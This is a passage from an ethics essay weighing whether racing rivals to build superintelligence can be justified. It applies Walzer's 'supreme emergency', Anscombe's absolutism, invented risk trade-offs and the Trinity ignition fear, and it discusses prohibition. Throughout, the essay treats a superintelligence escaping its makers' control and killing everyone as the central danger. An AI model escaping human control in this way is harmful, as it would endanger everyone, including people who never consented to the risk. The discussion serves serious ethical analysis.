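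2. Captured plans, an ultimatum or preparations for invasion show that it means to exterminate or expel a people, or to put one under permanent rule. A hostile speech or an old crime is not enough.
3. Independent tests show that systems like the rival's can do something decisive, such as tracking nuclear submarines reliably, and that the rival is months away from being able to use them for this.
4. The rival has refused a specific offer of equal limits with inspections, or inspectors have caught it breaking such limits.
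5. It is still catching up although other countries have stopped selling it advanced chips and have secured their own laboratories against theft.
6. The country that wants to build first has paused for long enough to matter, perhaps six months, and the rival has not slowed down.
7. Evaluators who don't work for the builders, and who have full access to their system, find that the builders can control it. There is also a credible plan for using it to stop the rival without starting the war it is meant to prevent.
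8. The government has published the conditions under which it will stop, and has given someone outside the project the power to enforce them.

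## Could an emergency license putting everyone at risk?

Even if a rival really were months away from a superintelligence that it meant to use for conquest, and building one first were the only way to stop it, the race argument would go beyond anything Walzer defended. The British raids killed people in German cities so that others could survive, but a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control could kill people everywhere, including the community that built it to save itself.

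The AI case is easier to excuse in one way, because a company that builds a superintelligence may kill nobody. Walzer's leader knows that his bombs will kill innocent people and can only hope that the killing helps.

But Walzer also says the threat must be far more immoral than the response, and the only loss he can imagine that is greater than the loss of a community is the destruction of humanity. Racing risks the greater loss to avoid the lesser one, which makes sense only if the greater loss is much less likely. Walzer also requires the leader to stop when the danger recedes and accept the blame afterwards, which nobody could do after human extinction.

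A supporter of racing can fairly point out that Walzer tolerated nuclear deterrence, which also endangers everyone, so he didn't think every risk to humanity was forbidden. But a government with nuclear missiles can leave them in their silos or dismantle them, a choice the makers of an escaped superintelligence would no longer have.

Katzke and Futerman quote the scholar Nathan Sears, who argues that no nation can outlive humanity, so a state that cares about its own survival should fear whatever threatens everyone. They reply that a state may still accept some risk of extinction if it thinks conquest is more likely. Whether it should accept that risk depends on how likely and how bad each outcome would be.

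### Trading one danger for another

The following figures are invented. If the United States doesn't race, there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival will dominate it and a 5 per cent chance of human extinction. If it races, the chance of domination falls to 5 per cent, because the United States will probably win, and the chance of extinction rises to 20 per cent, because both sides have less time for safety. The chance of avoiding both disasters is 75 per cent either way.

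If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and domination as a loss of *d*, the expected loss is 0.20*d* + 0.05 without racing and 0.05*d* + 0.20 with it. On these figures, racing is better only if *d* is greater than 1, that is, only for someone who thinks domination is worse than extinction.

Other figures give other answers. To find how bad domination must be, divide the extinction risk that racing adds by the domination risk that it removes:

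| Invented case | Domination and extinction without racing | Domination and extinction with racing | Racing is worth it if *d* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20% and 5% | 5% and 20% | 1 |
| More careful race | 20% and 5% | 5% and 10% | 1/3 |
| Very careful race | 20% and 5% | 5% and 8% | 1/5 |
| Race that barely helps | 20% and 5% | 15% and 20% | 3 |
| More dangerous rival | 40% and 5% | 5% and 20% | 3/7 |

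So racing can be reasonable for someone who thinks domination is much less bad than extinction, as long as racing adds little risk of extinction or greatly reduces the risk from the rival.

Most people in the worst dictatorships have wanted to go on living, and many have outlived the dictators, which suggests that *d* is well below 1. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be worse, and if it tortured most of its subjects, *d* might be above 1.

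The answer also depends on who is judging the outcomes. An American official might think Chinese rule over America almost as bad as extinction. For a farmer in Brazil, Chinese rule over America might change her life rather little, while extinction would kill her and her children. With 8 billion people alive, an extra 15 percentage points of extinction risk means 1.2 billion expected deaths, about 96 per cent of them outside the United States.

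Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. The three fear that reasoning like that behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a "double-digit risk of losing control". A person may prefer death to conquest for himself, but an official who acts on that preference also chooses for people the rival never threatened.

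### What the builders think the risk is

Some people who build AI have themselves put the risk of catastrophe in double digits. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, gave a 20 per cent chance of "annihilation". That September, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

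Other researchers are less worried. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was about 5 per cent. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June 2023 that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous".

These figures don't fit the comparison well. Amodei's includes disasters short of extinction, and none of them measures how much the risk would change if a particular company or country stopped. They are also personal judgments, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large risk to humanity's existence or that it posed none.

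Even so, people who give these estimates cannot easily claim that they didn't know about the risk. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The builders of the atomic bomb once faced a possible danger to everyone. Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, prints an interview in which Hans Bethe describes it. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to continue the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. According to an article quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear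 of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Oppenheimer also feared that the hydrogen in seawater might explode.

Bethe calculated that the nitrogen reaction was "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later studied it in more detail at Los Alamos, and in 1946, a year after the first test, he and two colleagues wrote up an analysis. They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen would react, and still found that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. At the most worrying temperature, which no planned bomb could produce, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains.

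They allowed for a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work, as Kent (2002) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. But they gave no estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

Compton apparently accepted a small risk of global catastrophe. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the Trinity test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million. He supposedly said the calculations had put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

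Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the number. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But in the 1970s Bethe had said that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the number, because he seems never to have corrected her. That is reasonable, but his silence is weak evidence, especially since he died only three years after the interview.

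The limit is a useful comparison whether or not it was his. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. A 10 per cent risk of extinction is more than 30,000 times as high.

Compton also told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. This is the opposite of "Better dead than Red", even though he had warned in 1942 that the Germans might bomb American cities the next year. The German threat still mattered, since Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* connects it with the decision that Compton and Oppenheimer then made. If the reported limit is genuine, Compton thought the war could justify a tiny risk to everyone.

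The comparison with AI is imperfect. The physicists understood the forces between nuclei well enough to show that the air wouldn't burn even under pessimistic assumptions. Nobody can yet show in the same way that a superintelligence would be safe. Hinton's and Musk's percentages may turn out to be as baseless as Compton's, and much too high. But Bethe could show by calculation why Compton's figure was wrong, and the AI companies have no comparable calculation.

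### Deaths that nobody intends

AI developers don't intend to kill anyone. They would be glad if their system turned out to be safe, so they resemble a pilot who aims at a factory more than one who aims at the people living around it. The absolute prohibition on choosing to kill innocent people as a means therefore doesn't directly apply to them.

Anscombe doesn't excuse every unintended death. She says that attacking factories and dockyards "as carefully as you can" isn't murder, even though it is statistically certain to kill some innocent people. But "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder", as in her example of the bombing of the dykes in Zeeland.

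Anscombe doesn't define unscrupulousness, but it surely covers someone who avoids finding out what his act may do, or who believes whichever estimate suits him. The Zeeland case suggests that it also covers someone who foresees the deaths but goes ahead for too small a reason, since anyone who bombs a dyke expects a flood.

If unscrupulousness includes acting for too small a reason, as well as refusing to look at the risk, developers can't clear themselves just by studying the risk honestly. A developer who concludes that there is a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and carries on is then in a worse position than one who never asked. He needs a reason grave enough to justify that chance. Saving a people from extermination might justify a very small risk to everyone, but gaining a share of the market could not.

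A race makes it harder to be scrupulous because it rewards whoever is least cautious. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries aiming to build artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Absolutists have trouble saying how large a risk must be before it is forbidden, as the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). The limit can't be zero, because then driving a car would be forbidden. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and five companies each run a project with an independent 4 per cent chance of killing everyone. Each company stays within the limit, but together they create a more than 18 per cent chance of killing everyone. A limit that looks strict for each company can therefore permit an intolerable total risk when they all follow it.

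### Risk without consent

Imposing a risk on people without asking them isn't always wrong. Drivers do this to pedestrians, and if everyone had a veto, nobody could build a power station. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that we may expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Traffic can meet this condition, because a pedestrian may need an ambulance or a delivery, and she may drive on other days.

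The race to superintelligence fits the supreme emergency argument badly. Everyone would share the danger, but only one country would gain military superiority. People elsewhere didn't choose the governments and companies taking the risk, and can't remove them.

A supporter of the race may answer that new medicines and faster growth would benefit everyone. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, thinks people can get such benefits from "Tool AI", powerful systems that don't combine all three of great autonomy, broad abilities and superhuman intelligence. He says large majorities of the public want slower and more careful development, and he would leave the decision about anything more powerful to "humanity as a whole". No institution can make that decision now, but governments could at least stop the builders from setting their own limits.

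Kent reached a similar conclusion about physics. Before a new collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, physicists studied whether it might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. In the first version of their review, they could show under one set of assumptions only that the risk was below 1 in 5,000, which they called "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped the remark after Kent criticised it. He stresses that 1 in 5,000 was an upper limit and that the true risk may have been zero, since the physicists had strong theoretical reasons to rule out the danger. But he thinks the public should agree on an acceptable risk in advance, and that experts with no stake in an experiment should assess it.

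Kent calculates that, to be consistent with the rules on radiation, the risk of global catastrophe should be no more than about one in a thousand trillion a year, even if we give no weight to future generations. This limit makes sense for a physics experiment that scientists can cancel safely, but it is less helpful when cancelling a project also leaves a serious risk, as supporters of the AI race believe is the case with AI.

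### AI built for massacre

A system meant for indiscriminate attack raises a different objection. Suppose a government builds an AI to spread a deadly disease through enemy cities, or to send drones to kill everyone in a district. The government needs these deaths to achieve its aim, so Anscombe's prohibition applies to using the system, however likely it is to escape control. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids developing the disease. Whether the people who build the AI share the guilt depends on the same arguments about purpose and intention that apply to the bomb's builders.

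Better control wouldn't answer this objection, because the system would be doing exactly what its makers intended.

The same goes for a machine that controls nuclear missiles aimed at cities. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think AI control might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Handing the decision to a machine doesn't remove the guilt, as Walzer said of automatic retaliation.

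General-purpose AI is harder to judge because the same system might plan a vaccination campaign or an epidemic. So an absolutist has to look at what its makers train it to do, which weapons they connect it to, and what orders they prepare.

### Prohibition and the risks of refusing

Aguirre wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. He proposes legal limits on the computing power companies may use to train and run AI, with security features in the chips to help enforce those limits. He would also make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for the harm they cause.

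In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with tens of thousands of others. They want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

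These conditions make the proposal different from the absolute bans on biological and chemical weapons. To sign it, people need only believe that it is wrong to build a superintelligence now, with so much unknown and so few people consenting, even if they don't think building one is wrong in itself.

But refusing to build a superintelligence also imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them, and this is the hardest objection for a prohibition to meet. For example, people may die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the people now alive, which would justify a delay of up to about thirteen years. If superintelligence could prevent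 every death, the same reduction would justify only sixteen months. Counting future generations would justify a longer delay in both cases, because extinction would prevent them from living.

The other risk is that someone more careless will build it. Suppose that a rival will go ahead whatever the United States does, and that without an American project the chances of domination and extinction are 20 per cent each. An American project reduces them to 5 and 15 per cent respectively, because the Americans are more careful and will probably finish first. In this case racing lowers both risks, so it is better whatever the value of *d*. Aschenbrenner hopes that racing will have roughly this effect.

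An absolutist can again blame the rival, but that answer worked better for Hamburg, where the alternative was to kill innocent people deliberately. Nobody running a careful AI project intends to do that, so an absolutist can't reject the project without comparing the risks. If it made everyone safer, she would have little reason to object.

The case for building is much weaker if the prohibition also binds the rival. Suppose that an agreement with good inspections leaves a 5 per cent chance of domination by a country that cheats and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Racing carries the same risk of domination but a 15 per cent risk of extinction. But if the rival fooled the inspectors and continued its project in secret, each risk would go back to 20 per cent, and the country that kept its promise would have left everyone in more danger than if it had raced.
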